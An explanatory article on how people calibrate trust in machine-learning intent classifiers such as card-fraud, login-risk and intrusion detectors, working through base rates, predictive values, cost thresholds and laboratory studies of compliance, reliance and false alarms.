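# How people calibrate their trust in machine-learning classifiers that judge intent

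## What is an intent classifier, and what does it mean to trust one correctly?

An intent classifier is a computer program that infers, from indirect evidence, what someone means to do or has authorised. Banks run them on card payments, companies on logins and network traffic, online platforms on posts and messages, and some firms now run them on the actions of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Many are learned classifiers, which sort cases using patterns fitted to data. These often work alongside rule-based detectors, which flag a case when it meets conditions a person wrote. Either kind can be wrong, so people have to decide how much to trust it. Researchers have studied that decision for decades under the name "trust in automation". Most of this research concerns machines that monitor or control aircraft, ships and factories, and machines that monitor people raise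 some additional problems.

### A payment and a login

Suppose someone uses a card number to buy a 900-dollar camera online at three in the morning. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes the layers of checks that such a request passes through, based on the system the researchers' industrial partner runs. The card issuer's server first checks the card's status, balance and spending limit within a few milliseconds. The request is then checked against written rules. Real rules are confidential, but the paper gives a realistic example that denies any online purchase from an unsecured website. This rule uses only the facts in the request, not the cardholder's history. The camera shop has a secure website, so the rule does not apply and the payment goes through.

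The learned classifier comes next and has more to work with. Software adds the cardholder's average spending, the number of purchases that day, the location of the last one and so on, and the classifier turns the whole list into an estimated probability of fraud. No single item has to be strange. Plenty of people buy cameras and plenty of people shop at night, but for a cardholder who has only ever bought groceries in the afternoon, the combination may score high. (Written rules can produce scores too. In another of the paper's specimens, a purchase less than an hour after one on a different continent gets a fraud score of 0.95. An investigator picked that number. The classifier's number comes from past cases.)

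A score raises an alarm only when it crosses a threshold. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a guide for merchants who use the payment company's fraud tool, describes a scale from 0 to 99. By default, scores from 65 to 74 count as elevated risk and scores of 75 or above as high risk. Stripe blocks high-risk payments but lets elevated-risk ones through, and on some plans the merchant's staff can review them. In the bank's system, the threshold depends on staffing. Investigators can check only a few alerts a day, so they take the riskiest payments, phone the cardholders, and block the card if the cardholder denies making the payment.

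Rules and classifiers are often used in the same system. *ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020) describes modern fraud systems as a learned model followed by written rules, which use the model's score to accept a payment, decline it or send it to an analyst. One example in Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* requests an extra identity check whenever the risk level is above normal and the amount is over 25 dollars. A person wrote that rule, but the risk level it uses comes from a model.

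In the login example, an employee's account signs in from Lisbon at nine o'clock and from Singapore at eleven. Microsoft's documentation for Entra ID Protection describes a detection called "impossible travel", which amounts to checking whether the time between sign-ins from two distant locations is shorter than the journey takes. Anyone can check this with a map and a clock. If the account instead signs in from the right city, but with a new browser on an unknown network, the travel condition is not met. A learned detection called "unfamiliar sign-in properties" compares the sign-in with that user's stored history of locations, devices, browsers and network addresses, and raises an alarm if the mismatch is large enough.

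The output here is a risk level of low, medium or high. Microsoft defines sign-in risk as the probability that the request does not come from the account's authorised owner. Each organisation then sets its own policy, for instance requiring a second proof of identity at medium risk. The first person to respond to an alarm may therefore be the person signing in, who confirms their identity on a phone and carries on working. Administrators investigate any alarms this does not resolve.

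Each of these checks has four possible outcomes.

| | The owner did not authorise it | The owner authorised it |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Hit: the bank stops a thief | False alarm: the bank stops a customer |
| **No alarm** | Miss: the thief gets the camera | Correct silence: the customer gets the camera |

The hit rate is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Moving the threshold moves both together. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2014), built four alarms for a laboratory task that show the trade well. One had a hit rate of 67% and a false positive rate of 3%. The others had 75% and 5%, 85% and 10%, and 91% and 15%. By the standard measure of sensitivity all four are about equally good at telling signal from noise. That measure is

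d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, and it comes to roughly 2.3 each time. Choosing among the four is a decision about which mistake costs more. Payment companies have mostly made that decision in the customer's favour at the checkout: according to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), real-time checks put a priority on not blocking genuine payments, which leaves much of the fraud for investigators to find afterwards.

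Neither rate gives the probability that a particular alarm is right (the positive predictive value), because that also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly harmful. Both rates also differ from the false-alarm share, the share of alarms that are false, which some papers confusingly call the "false alarm rate".

### Why intent is harder to judge than a fault

A textbook example of a warning system is a cockpit light that signals ice in the carburettor. Ice is either present or not, and if the pilot applies heat and the engine recovers, the warning was correct.

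A payment is fraudulent if the cardholder did not consent to it, but a payment record doesn't directly show consent. A teenager who borrows a parent's card with permission produces the same record as one who takes it without asking, with the same card, shop and amount. The classifier can only estimate how often payments with similar records have turned out to be fraudulent.

Even that estimate depends on somebody finding out what happened, which takes time. Investigators phone only a small fraction of cardholders. For everyone else, as Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain, the bank waits for a complaint and labels the payment genuine if none arrives within a set period, such as a month. Thefts that nobody noticed get the same label, and the next version of the classifier trains on those labels. Card networks typically give cardholders 120 days to dispute a charge, according to Stripe's *How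 disputes work*, and the dispute itself can take another two or three months. Legal cases can take even longer. In May 2017 a French customer disputed withdrawals made with a card that he said he had never received. The first withdrawal was two months old, the law firm Hogan Lovells notes, and the French courts refused him a refund because he had reported too late. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) ruled in August 2025 on how the 13-month limit for such reports fits with the duty to report without undue delay.

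Judgments about blocked payments are harder to check, because a payment that never went through has no outcome to observe. Stripe alters the reported risk score on a small subset of payments, partly to measure its false positive rate.

When a verdict does arrive, it may be wrong. Stripe's *An introduction to payment disputes* warns merchants that some cardholders dispute charges they made, either on purpose or because they don't recognise them. The card issuer decides these cases at its sole discretion. A "fraud" label in the training data therefore records the outcome of a dispute, which usually but not always corresponds to a theft.

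Physical faults can be hidden too, and engineers sometimes learn about a hairline crack years late, so on those two counts intent differs from a fault only by degree. The difference in kind is that a person can respond to being judged. A thief who learns about the travel check, for example, can connect through a server in the victim's own city. Aparício and colleagues illustrate the result with an alert rule that is often right when an analyst adds it but eventually alerts only on legitimate payments, because the fraudsters have changed their strategies while the rule stayed the same. A good record last year is therefore weaker evidence about an intent classifier than about an ice detector. Laboratory studies of trust also rarely include anyone who is trying to beat the alarm, so although their concepts carry over fairly safely to adversarial settings, their numerical results may not.

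### Three groups of "users"

Studies of trust in classifiers speak of "users", and the word covers people in very different positions.

Analysts review alarms. They include the bank's investigators and the staff of a security operations centre, who monitor an organisation's networks. They see the classifier's output all day, and false alarms waste their time.

Delegators hand decisions over to the classifier. A merchant who signs up for Stripe's *Radar risk settings* chooses a goal, such as "maximize protection" or "maximize revenue", and the system then manages the blocking threshold. Delegators may never look at a case, but they pay for the mistakes. Stripe tells merchants that they remain responsible for the payments they accept, including any that turn out to be fraudulent.

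The last group is the people whose actions the classifier judges, such as a cardholder at checkout or an employee logging in. They rarely see a score and usually discover the classifier when it stops them. This group also includes thieves and, increasingly, programs, since Microsoft now has a preview of risk detections for autonomous AI agents.

The owner of a small shop may belong to two groups, first choosing the setting and then reviewing the queue. Still, a finding about one group may not hold for another. An analyst who sees hundreds of outcomes has at least some evidence for judging the classifier, while a customer with one declined payment has almost none.

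### Trust, and what people do with it

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) brought together research on trust between people and research on trust in machines. It defines trust as an attitude of expecting that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and that person has something to lose. This definition fits analysts and delegators well, but it fits the people being judged less well, because the classifier serves the bank or the employer first, and an honest customer wants both protection from thieves and a payment that goes through.

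Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from acting on an alarm, which is behaviour. They argue that beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions lead to action only as far as circumstances allow. An investigator who trusts an alarm may skip it because the shift ends in ten minutes, while a colleague who thinks it worthless may still phone the cardholder because the bank's procedures require it. Because circumstances also affect behaviour, an experiment that counts clicks measures trust only indirectly.

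Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. They also describe two other properties, resolution and specificity, which matter as much for intent classifiers as the overall level of trust. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability; someone with poor resolution trusts an excellent detector about as much as a mediocre one. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function and moment rather than to the system as a whole.

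Microsoft's login detections show why trust that is right on average is not enough. The "leaked credentials" alarm fires only after the service confirms that a stolen password matches the user's current one, so it is always high risk. The "anomalous token" alarm responds to odd features in the digital pass that keeps a user logged in, and Microsoft warns that its low- and medium-risk cases are more likely than normal to be false. An administrator who places the same moderate trust in both alarms may be right on average but wrong about each. The unfamiliar-properties detection stays off for at least the first five days of a new account while the system gathers history, so the lack of an alarm during that time gives no information about whether a login is safe.

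What can people base their trust on? Lee and See give three grounds:

- **Performance** is what the machine does: its reliability and its record so far.
- **Process** is how it works, and whether its method suits the situation.
- **Purpose** is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that.

An administrator can judge the impossible-travel condition on process alone, by reading it. The payment classifier is harder to judge because its record is incomplete, for the reasons above, and because investigators can neither interpret the learned model nor edit it, as Dal Pozzolo and colleagues note. (Written rules are not always transparent either, as security practitioners told Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues in *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*.) The remaining ground for trust is purpose, which can be unclear when the merchant chose "maximize revenue" and the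 customer doesn't know it. Lee and See report that trust with several grounds tends to be robust and trust with a single ground fragile. If so, trust in a learned intent classifier probably starts out more fragile than trust in an engine alarm of equal accuracy.

The standard vocabulary for people's behaviour towards automation comes from *Humans and automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997). Use means voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse means neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See link overtrust to misuse and distrust to disuse, and give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left a faulty navigation system uncorrected for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

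Parasuraman and Riley mostly blame disuse on the design, not the operator. Disuse commonly follows from false alarms, which often occur because whoever set the threshold ignored the base rate. An analyst who ignores a detector that is nearly always wrong may be well calibrated. Parasuraman and Riley use a fourth term, abuse, for designers and managers automating a task without regard for how this affects the people who remain.

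Misuse and disuse describe how a person uses a machine overall. For alarms, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) usefully separates the response to a signal from the response to its absence. Compliance is acting on an alarm, and reliance is relaxing one's own checks when no alarm sounds. (Some papers use "reliance" for following a machine's advice in general, and Zuniga and colleagues use the two words the other way round.) Compliance makes sense to the extent that an alarm usually means there is a problem, and reliance to the extent that silence usually means there is none.

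Automation bias is relying on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking the available evidence. For example, an investigator might mark a payment as fraud because it scored 92, without checking the cardholder's travel booking, which is open on the same screen. Alarm fatigue is responding to alarms more slowly, less strongly or less carefully after many that needed no action. The same investigator can show both in one shift, clicking past the fortieth alert without reading it out of alarm fatigue, and never opening a payment that raised no alert out of automation bias.

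## How much should a user believe an alarm, or a silence?

When fraud is rare, the chance that a flagged payment is fraudulent can be far lower than the detector's accuracy suggests. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, give the example of an airport scanner that is right 95% of the time, both for bags that contain a threat and for bags that don't. If one bag in a hundred contains a threat, a bag that sets off the alarm has only a 16% chance of containing one. They add that a detector's error rates are often easy to find, but its predictive values (the chances that an alarm or a silence is correct) are not, so users have to work those out themselves.

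### From error rates to predictive values

Let b be the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false positive rate. Of all cases, a share b × h are harmful and raise an alarm, and a share (1 − b) × f are harmless and raise one anyway. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the harmful part of that total:

PPV = b × h / [b × h + (1 − b) × f]

The same reasoning gives the negative predictive value (NPV), the harmless part of the cases that raise no alarm:

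NPV = (1 − b) × (1 − f) / [(1 − b) × (1 − f) + b × (1 − h)]

Both formulas come from Bayes' theorem, which turns the probability of an alarm given fraud into the probability of fraud given an alarm. Counting cases is easier. For example, a classifier with a hit rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% might screen 100,000 card payments, of which 100 are fraudulent.

| | Fraudulent | Genuine | Total |
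|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| **No alarm** | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |

The PPV is 90 out of 1,089, or 8.3%, so eleven of every twelve alarms are false. Among the silent payments about 1 in 9,900 is fraudulent, which makes the NPV 99.99%. Overall the classifier is right about 99% of payments, but that figure is no guide to either an alarm or a silence. (A program that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.9% of them.)

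The low PPV is mostly due to the base rate. If one payment in ten were fraudulent, the same classifier would have a PPV of 91%. People who estimate such probabilities intuitively tend to ignore the base rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. A better detector may not help much. Getty, Swets and colleagues point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995) that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low PPV.

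### Axelsson's argument about rare attacks

Axelsson applied this arithmetic to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) and developed it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Axelsson assumes a small installation with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. Its computers write a million log records a day. There are two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions.

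With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the officer gets about one false alarm a day. If the detector also catches both intrusions, two in three alarms are true. With a more realistic hit rate of 70%, the PPV is 58%. Even a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms a day against at most two true ones, and the PPV falls to about 2%. Raising the hit rate can't fix this, because going from 70% to 100% adds less than one true alarm a day. Axelsson therefore concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms is what limits an intrusion detector. Silence raised no such concern, since the NPV stays close to 100% whatever the hit rate.

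Axelsson compared the 1-in-100,000 standard with published tests of real detectors. Two anomaly detectors, which flag departures from a user's normal behaviour, had false positive rates at least ten times too high. The best signature detector, which matches activity against descriptions of known attacks, came close to the standard in a large evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA. Two trained detectors in another study also came close, so hand-written detectors weren't consistently better than learned ones. However, the DARPA traffic was simulated, and Axelsson left open how well any of these results would hold in the field.

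The arithmetic is sound, but some of its inputs were guesses. Axelsson calls the basic probabilities subjective. He also predicts that an officer would soon ignore alarms if half of them were false, but he based this on research on power stations, paper mills and ships because nobody had run the experiment with security staff. An alarm with a low PPV can still be useful. At ten minutes each, a hundred alarms a day take about 17 hours to check, which a larger team might be able to manage. Whether the team should spend that time depends on how much harm the intrusions would do.

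### When a check is worth its cost

Say that phoning a cardholder costs 5 dollars in staff time and, if the payment is fraudulent, prevents a loss of 200 dollars. Checking a payment with fraud probability p then saves 200 × p on average, so the call pays when

p > 5 / 200 = 2.5%

An alarm is worth checking if its PPV exceeds the cost of a check divided by the loss the check prevents. A PPV of 8.3% is well above that threshold. Phoning about all 1,089 alarms costs 5,445 dollars and saves 18,000, even though 999 of the calls go to customers whose payments were genuine. A payment that raises no alarm carries an expected loss of 2 cents, so it is not worth a call. By the same rule, alarms with a PPV of 2% are worth investigating if an intrusion costs more than fifty times as much as a check.

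The threshold depends on practical details. If only half the cardholders answer the phone in time, a call prevents 100 dollars of fraud on average and the threshold doubles to 5%. If investigators have time for only fifty calls, each call also costs whatever the next-best one would have saved. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov et al., 2026) similarly distinguishes a false positive rate from a false positive cost, which is an expected sum of money that depends on both the rate and the prior probability.

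How much a user should believe an alarm also depends on what they are about to do. Suppose the bank can block a payment without phoning, and a wrongful block costs it 50 dollars in lost business. Blocking is cheaper than phoning only when the expected cost of a wrongful block, 50 × (1 − p), is below 5 dollars, which requires a fraud probability above 90%. Investigators should then ignore payments with a fraud probability below 2.5%, phone about those between 2.5% and 90%, and block the rest. At the checkout, where there is no time to phone, blocking is cheaper than letting the payment through when the probability is above 50 / (50 + 200) = 20%. A PPV of 8.3% is below both blocking thresholds, so an alarm with that PPV justifies a phone call but not a block.

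In laboratory tasks, people roughly adjust their trust to how often alarms and silences are correct. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined earlier experiments and counted checking the machine's output separately from accepting it blindly. People acted on alarms without checking more often when the PPV (the share of alarms that are correct) was higher, and accepted silences without checking more often when the NPV (the share of silences that are correct) was higher. They checked more often when the automation was worse.

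### What the user sees when fraudsters adapt

So far the hit rate has stayed fixed. Now suppose the fraudsters learn what triggers an alarm, so the classifier catches only 50 of their 100 payments. It still treats genuine payments as before.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 50% |
| Alarms | 1,089 | 1,049 |
| PPV | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Frauds among silent payments | 10 | 50 |
| Share of silent payments that are fraudulent | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 2,000 |

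The queue of alarms shrinks by less than 4%. An investigator who makes fifty calls a day finds two or three frauds where there used to be about four, and might notice this after a few weeks. The investigator would see the same drop if the classifier were as good as ever and fraud had fallen from 100 cases to about 56. The bank would then have fewer thieves, but here the classifier has got worse and five times as many thefts go undetected. Investigators can't tell from the alarms which has happened, and the cardholder complaints that would tell them arrive late.

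The investigator's best response to an alarm hardly changes. Phoning is still worthwhile, and would be until the hit rate fell to about 26%. If only half the cardholders answer, however, it is no longer worthwhile, because 4.8% of alarms are fraud, just under the 5% threshold. The best response to an ordinary silent payment doesn't change at all, because the expected loss has risen only from 2 cents to 10. Yet the bank loses another 8,000 dollars on the 40 extra frauds it misses. Whoever maintains the classifier most needs to know about the change, but may never see the queue. The best response does change for large silent payments. If they are as likely to be fraudulent as small ones, a 5-dollar check is now worthwhile above about 9,900 dollars, down from about 49,500.

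The DARPA evaluation found a similar pattern with staged attacks. Axelsson reports that the detectors' hit rates fell sharply on new kinds of attack, while their false positive rates did not rise correspondingly. Axelsson suspected that this was only because the harmless traffic in the test resembled the training data. If so, both rates could be worse on a real network.

### Combining the alarm with other evidence

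Meyer, who separated compliance from reliance, also worked out how an ideal user would respond to an alarm and to a silence. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, summarises the conclusion that compliance should depend on the PPV and not on the NPV, and reliance on the NPV and not on the PPV. Once an alarm has sounded, the user knows that the payment is in the top row of the table, so the bottom row has no bearing on it. A user should therefore respond in the same way to alarms from two classifiers with the same PPV, even if one of them misses far more fraud.

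The rule concerns predictive values, which is not quite the same as types of error. A lower hit rate reduces both the PPV and the NPV, as the adaptation example shows, so an increase in misses can be a good reason to change both responses. (In experiments people do not keep the two apart, and false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance.)

Most investigators can also look at the case itself. They should multiply the odds of fraud after an alarm by how many times more common their own evidence is in fraud than in genuine payments. In the original example, the odds after an alarm are 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. If the delivery address changed an hour before the purchase, and such changes are ten times as common in fraud, the odds become 10 to 11, a probability of about 47%. If the cardholder instead has a flight booking to the city where the purchase took place, and such bookings are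 twenty times as common with genuine payments, the odds fall to 1 to 222. That is a probability of less than half a percent, so the investigator can skip the call.

An investigator needs much stronger evidence to overrule a silence than an alarm. If a payment doesn't trigger an alarm, the odds that it is fraudulent start at about 1 to 9,900, so the changed address raises the probability of fraud only to about 0.1%. To justify a call, the evidence would have to be about 250 times as common in fraudulent payments as in legitimate ones. After the fraudsters adapt, about 50 times as common is enough, so an investigator who doesn't know they have adapted will dismiss some suspicions that deserve a call.

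This multiplication is valid only if the classifier hasn't already used the evidence. If it has already used the changed address, an investigator who multiplies by ten counts the address twice. Investigators often can't tell which facts a learned classifier used, so the safest evidence is something it could not have had, such as what the cardholder says on the phone.

Wiczorek and colleagues tested how well people combine a cue with what they see for themselves. Sixty students looked at blurred grids of digits and judged whether each contained a 3. In the aided rounds, a red or green cue before each grid indicated whether it did. Copying the weaker cues would have given a sensitivity (d′) of 1.93, and copying the better ones 3.03. In the last round, when they had both the cue and the grid, the students achieved only 1.46 and 2.39. Someone who combines evidence properly can't do worse than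 by copying the cue, so these students gave it too little weight.

People also make the opposite error. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students only partly adjusted their responses to how informative a warning was, and they kept responding to warnings that carried no valid information. Lee and See use the term "poor resolution" for giving too little weight to good warnings and too much to worthless ones.

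### Measuring miscalibration

Researchers most often count how many wrong outputs people follow and how many right ones they reject. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people sort images with advice that supposedly came from an AI. They accepted 45% of the wrong advice and rejected 14% of the right advice. The participants had sorted the same images alone in an earlier session, which the researchers needed to distinguish following the advice from already agreeing with it. About half of the wrong advice that participants accepted matched a mistake they had made in that session, so the 45% figure overstates their overtrust. When the advice contradicted their earlier answer, they switched to it about 35% of the time if it was wrong and about 74% of the time if it was right.

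Even the corrected counts indicate miscalibration only when the person had some way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, or when following the output did more harm than good. A person with no evidence except advice that is right nine times in ten should always follow it, even though that means following all of the wrong advice. Similarly, an investigator who phones about every alarm in the payment example is right to do so, despite acting on 999 wrong outputs.

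Signal detection theory offers a measure that separates willingness to say "target" from the ability to spot one. Wiczorek and colleagues calculate a person's threshold as

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false positive rate)]

where both rates describe the person's own answers. A lower c means that the person needs less evidence to report a target. Compliance is the drop in c after an alarm, compared with having no cue, and reliance is the rise in c after an all-clear. Zero means that the cue made no difference.

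Theory also gives the right size for the shift. If targets and non-targets are equally common and both mistakes are equally bad, an alarm should lower the threshold by ln[PPV / (1 − PPV)] / d′, where d′ is the person's unaided sensitivity. For an alarm with a PPV of 90% and a person with a d′ of 1, the shift should be about 2.2. A smaller shift means the person complies too little. Measuring the shift requires a known right answer for each case and trials without a cue, and a bank usually has neither.

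A more direct approach is to estimate trust and trustworthiness on the same scale and compare them. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) presents a chatbot that does this during a conversation. It calculates a trust score between 0 and 1 from the user's ratings and whether the user accepts its answers, then subtracts a trustworthiness score. A difference above a small positive threshold counts as over-trust, and a difference below the matching negative threshold counts as under-trust.

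The trial's results depend heavily on its two scales. The trustworthiness score started at 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general-knowledge benchmark, while users' initial trust scores averaged 0.658. All fifteen sessions therefore began in "under-trust" before anyone had exchanged a message with the chatbot. After that, the trustworthiness score changed only when an observer recorded an event and judged its severity. The trust score didn't change after 16 of the 25 times the researchers degraded the chatbot's answers. Users may have missed the faults, or the score may have been too coarse to register their reaction. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown the two scores to be comparable. A single trustworthiness score also can't represent both a fraud classifier's PPV of 8.3% and its NPV of 99.99%.

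### Why questionnaires and behaviour diverge

How much people say they trust a classifier often doesn't match what they do. In the image-sorting experiment, the share of correct advice began at about 90%, fell in steps to 45% and then returned to 90%. Performance dropped and then recovered completely. Peters and Scharlau report that stated trust also dropped but did not recover, although people apparently used the advice as much as before.

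Du and colleagues found that the statistics people were given about a detector affected how they used it, but did not significantly affect how much they said they trusted it. Sixty people steered simulated drones while a detector looked for threats in the drones' photographs. Some were told the detector's predictive values, meaning how often its alarms and its silences were right. Others were told its overall success rate, and others how often it raised an alarm when there was a threat and stayed silent when there was none. With the less reliable detector, people who knew the predictive values left unchecked 84% of the cases in which it was silent, compared with 47% and 38% in the other two groups.

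Du and colleagues treat 92%, this detector's NPV, as the ideal rate of reliance, but the cost threshold suggests otherwise. If silent cases look alike, checking is worthwhile for all of them or for none, and checking a random 8% would find only about 8% of the missed threats. Relying more on the detector was probably still an improvement here, since unnecessary checks took time from steering, but a user whose reliance rate matches the NPV is not necessarily calibrated.

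Part of the divergence may arise because both experiments used a single trust rating, which can't separate trust in alarms from trust in silences. But even a perfect questionnaire would not predict behaviour by itself, because behaviour also depends on the stakes. An investigator who believes that 8.3% of alarms are true should phone about a 200-dollar payment but not a 40-dollar one, for which at least 12.5% of alarms would have to be true to justify the call. Boredom also affects behaviour. Some of the drone pilots told the researchers that they checked the photographs more often than they needed to because the steering was dull.

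## What do repeated false alarms do to people?

In the payment example, eleven of every twelve alarms are false, but an investigator should still phone about every one. After a few weeks, most people would probably start skipping some of the calls. Researchers call it the cry-wolf effect when false alarms make people respond to alarms more slowly or disregard them.

"Alarm fatigue" describes much the same behaviour, but tiredness is only one possible cause. An investigator who skips the fortieth alarm of the day may be tired or bored, and reading less carefully. They may have learned that alarms of this kind are seldom worth a call, which is rational discounting and may be correct. Or they may be overloaded. If the queue holds 200 alarms and there is time for only fifty, a well-rested investigator who fully trusts the classifier would skip this one too. A rest break would help with fatigue,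 a better classifier with discounting, and a second investigator with overload, but the bank's records would look the same in all three cases.

### Compliance and reliance in the laboratory

An ideal user of a detector with many false alarms but no misses would doubt its alarms but still trust it when it stayed silent. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a technical report that became a journal article the next year, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether people do this. They had 32 students use a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge's safe range changed every 30 seconds, and the students had to work out the new range (for example, 5,500 plus or minus 800) and press a key if the needle left it.

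Some students did this unaided. The others had an automated aid that spoke in a synthetic voice when it detected a failure, and they knew in advance which kind of mistake it made. Each student had 80 trials, half of them with a real failure.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Many false alarms | Many misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Misses | – | 0 | 0 | 32 |
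| Correct silences | – | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| PPV | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| NPV | – | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Student's sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |

Students with the false-alarm-prone voice did worse on the gauge than students with no help. As expected, they complied less, taking 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect aid. They still listened to the voice, eventually accepting 93% of the true alarms, but they checked the gauge first, which is sensible when 44% of alarms are false. Their checking was far from perfect, because they also accepted 35% of the false alarms. Misses had no such effect on compliance, and students with the miss-prone voice responded to its few alarms in 0.37 seconds.

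The false alarms also reduced reliance. In the seconds before the voice spoke, these students' joystick error was roughly twice that of students with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues infer that they were glancing at the gauge unnecessarily, since this voice never missed a failure. The miss-prone voice also drew attention away from the joystick, but students using it had good reason to check the gauge because it did miss failures. The difference in joystick error between the two faulty aids was not statistically significant.

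Some of the glancing may have been reasonable preparation. The voice spoke on 72 of the 80 trials, so students who expected an alarm and knew they would have to check it had reason to work out the safe range beforehand. Dixon and colleagues considered a version of this idea, but such preparation should have made the students faster, and they were slower than people with no aid. The researchers also suggest that the voice itself was distracting, or that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and lose trust in the whole device.

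Wiczorek and colleagues removed most of these complications in their experiment with the blurred grids. A red or green cue appeared on every trial, and students learned after each answer whether they had been right, so false alarms and misses were equally visible. In two of the groups, the green cue was right 90% of the time, but the red cue was right 95% of the time in one group and 75% in the other. Students in the 95% group took some account of green cues. The researchers found no sign that green cues affected thresholds in the 75% group, although the ideal shift was between 1.5 and 2.2 by the formula given earlier.

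This is the best evidence that false alarms reduce trust more than they should. It makes sense to discount a red cue that is wrong a quarter of the time, but not to ignore a green cue that is right nine times out of ten. Making green cues less reliable, however, had no measurable effect on how students responded to red ones. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people fear causing a miss more than a false alarm, so any sign of unreliability makes them go back to checking for themselves.

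A later attempt to replicate the asymmetry mostly failed. In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, Bartlett and McCarley (2018) had people screen simulated baggage with an aid prone to either misses or false alarms. People with the false-alarm-prone aid were slower to report a target that was there, but otherwise the two kinds of error showed no general difference in their effects on speed or accuracy. "False alarms are worse than misses" is therefore too strong as a general rule. The slower response to true alarms appeared in both this experiment and Dixon's, so it is safer to apply to fraud or intrusion detection. The loss of reliance is less certain, although it might be greater at a bank than in these experiments, because an investigator discovers a false alarm by phoning the cardholder but may never hear about a miss.

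### Login alarms at two false-alarm shares

None of those students was judging what another person meant to do. Layman and Roden (2023) came closer to testing such judgments in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. They recruited 52 volunteers through computing courses and the IT security office at a university in North Carolina, and excluded one who failed an attention check. The volunteers played junior security analysts who had to escalate or dismiss 50 "impossible travel" alarms, like the one in the login example.

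Each alarm listed the two cities, the hours between the logins, the numbers of successful and failed attempts, the type of internet provider and the probability that the user was on a VPN (a service that can make a user appear to be somewhere else). The volunteers also had a "playbook" of typical travel times and rules of thumb. The false alarms had innocent causes such as a VPN, a mobile phone or a trip that was barely possible. As in much real security work, nobody told the volunteers how reliable the detector was or whether their answers were right.

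For 25 people half of the alarms were false, and for the other 26 the false-alarm share was 86%.

| | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| True and false alarms | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
| True alarms escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Escalations that were correct (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Time to finish (median) | 13.4 min | 18.8 min |
| All decisions that were correct (mean) | 75% | 76% |

The third row shows a large drop in what Layman and Roden call precision, which is the PPV of the analyst's own decisions. By Bayes' theorem, precision falls when true cases become rarer, even if the analyst is as good as before. The drop alone therefore doesn't support their conclusion that a detector with a false-alarm share of 50% would make analysts much more accurate.

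The size of that fall is easy to work out. In the first group, correct escalations outnumbered wrong ones by 4 to 1, from equal numbers of true and false alarms. The second group had only 7 true alarms for every 43 false ones. With unchanged skill, its odds would be

4 × 7/43 ≈ 0.65

which corresponds to a precision of 0.65 / 1.65, or about 0.39. The second group's median was 0.33 and its mean was 0.42, one on each side of that figure. Nearly all of the drop is therefore what the change in base rate would produce by itself, and it is no evidence of fatigue or distrust.

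The other averages are consistent with this. They imply that the first group escalated roughly 28% of its false alarms and the second roughly 23%, though these rates are imprecise because they come from averages over people. The second group escalated more false alarms in total because it saw more of them. One of its members admitted to escalating doubtful cases "so that a threat would not go unnoticed", which is close to the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. An employer would still prefer the first detector, since wrong escalations waste a senior analyst's time, but that detector wouldn't make the junior analysts any better.

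The second group also spent longer on each alarm, 21.4 seconds against 15.6 in the first, but this difference is harder to interpret. Layman and Roden suggest that people working with an unreliable detector check more carefully, or that the second group saw too few true alarms to learn what one looks like. The different mix of true and false alarms could also explain the gap by itself. If everyone took about 24 seconds to dismiss a false alarm and about 8 seconds to recognise a true one, the averages would match those observed. Comparing the times for true and false alarms within each group would settle this, and the researchers list that as future work.

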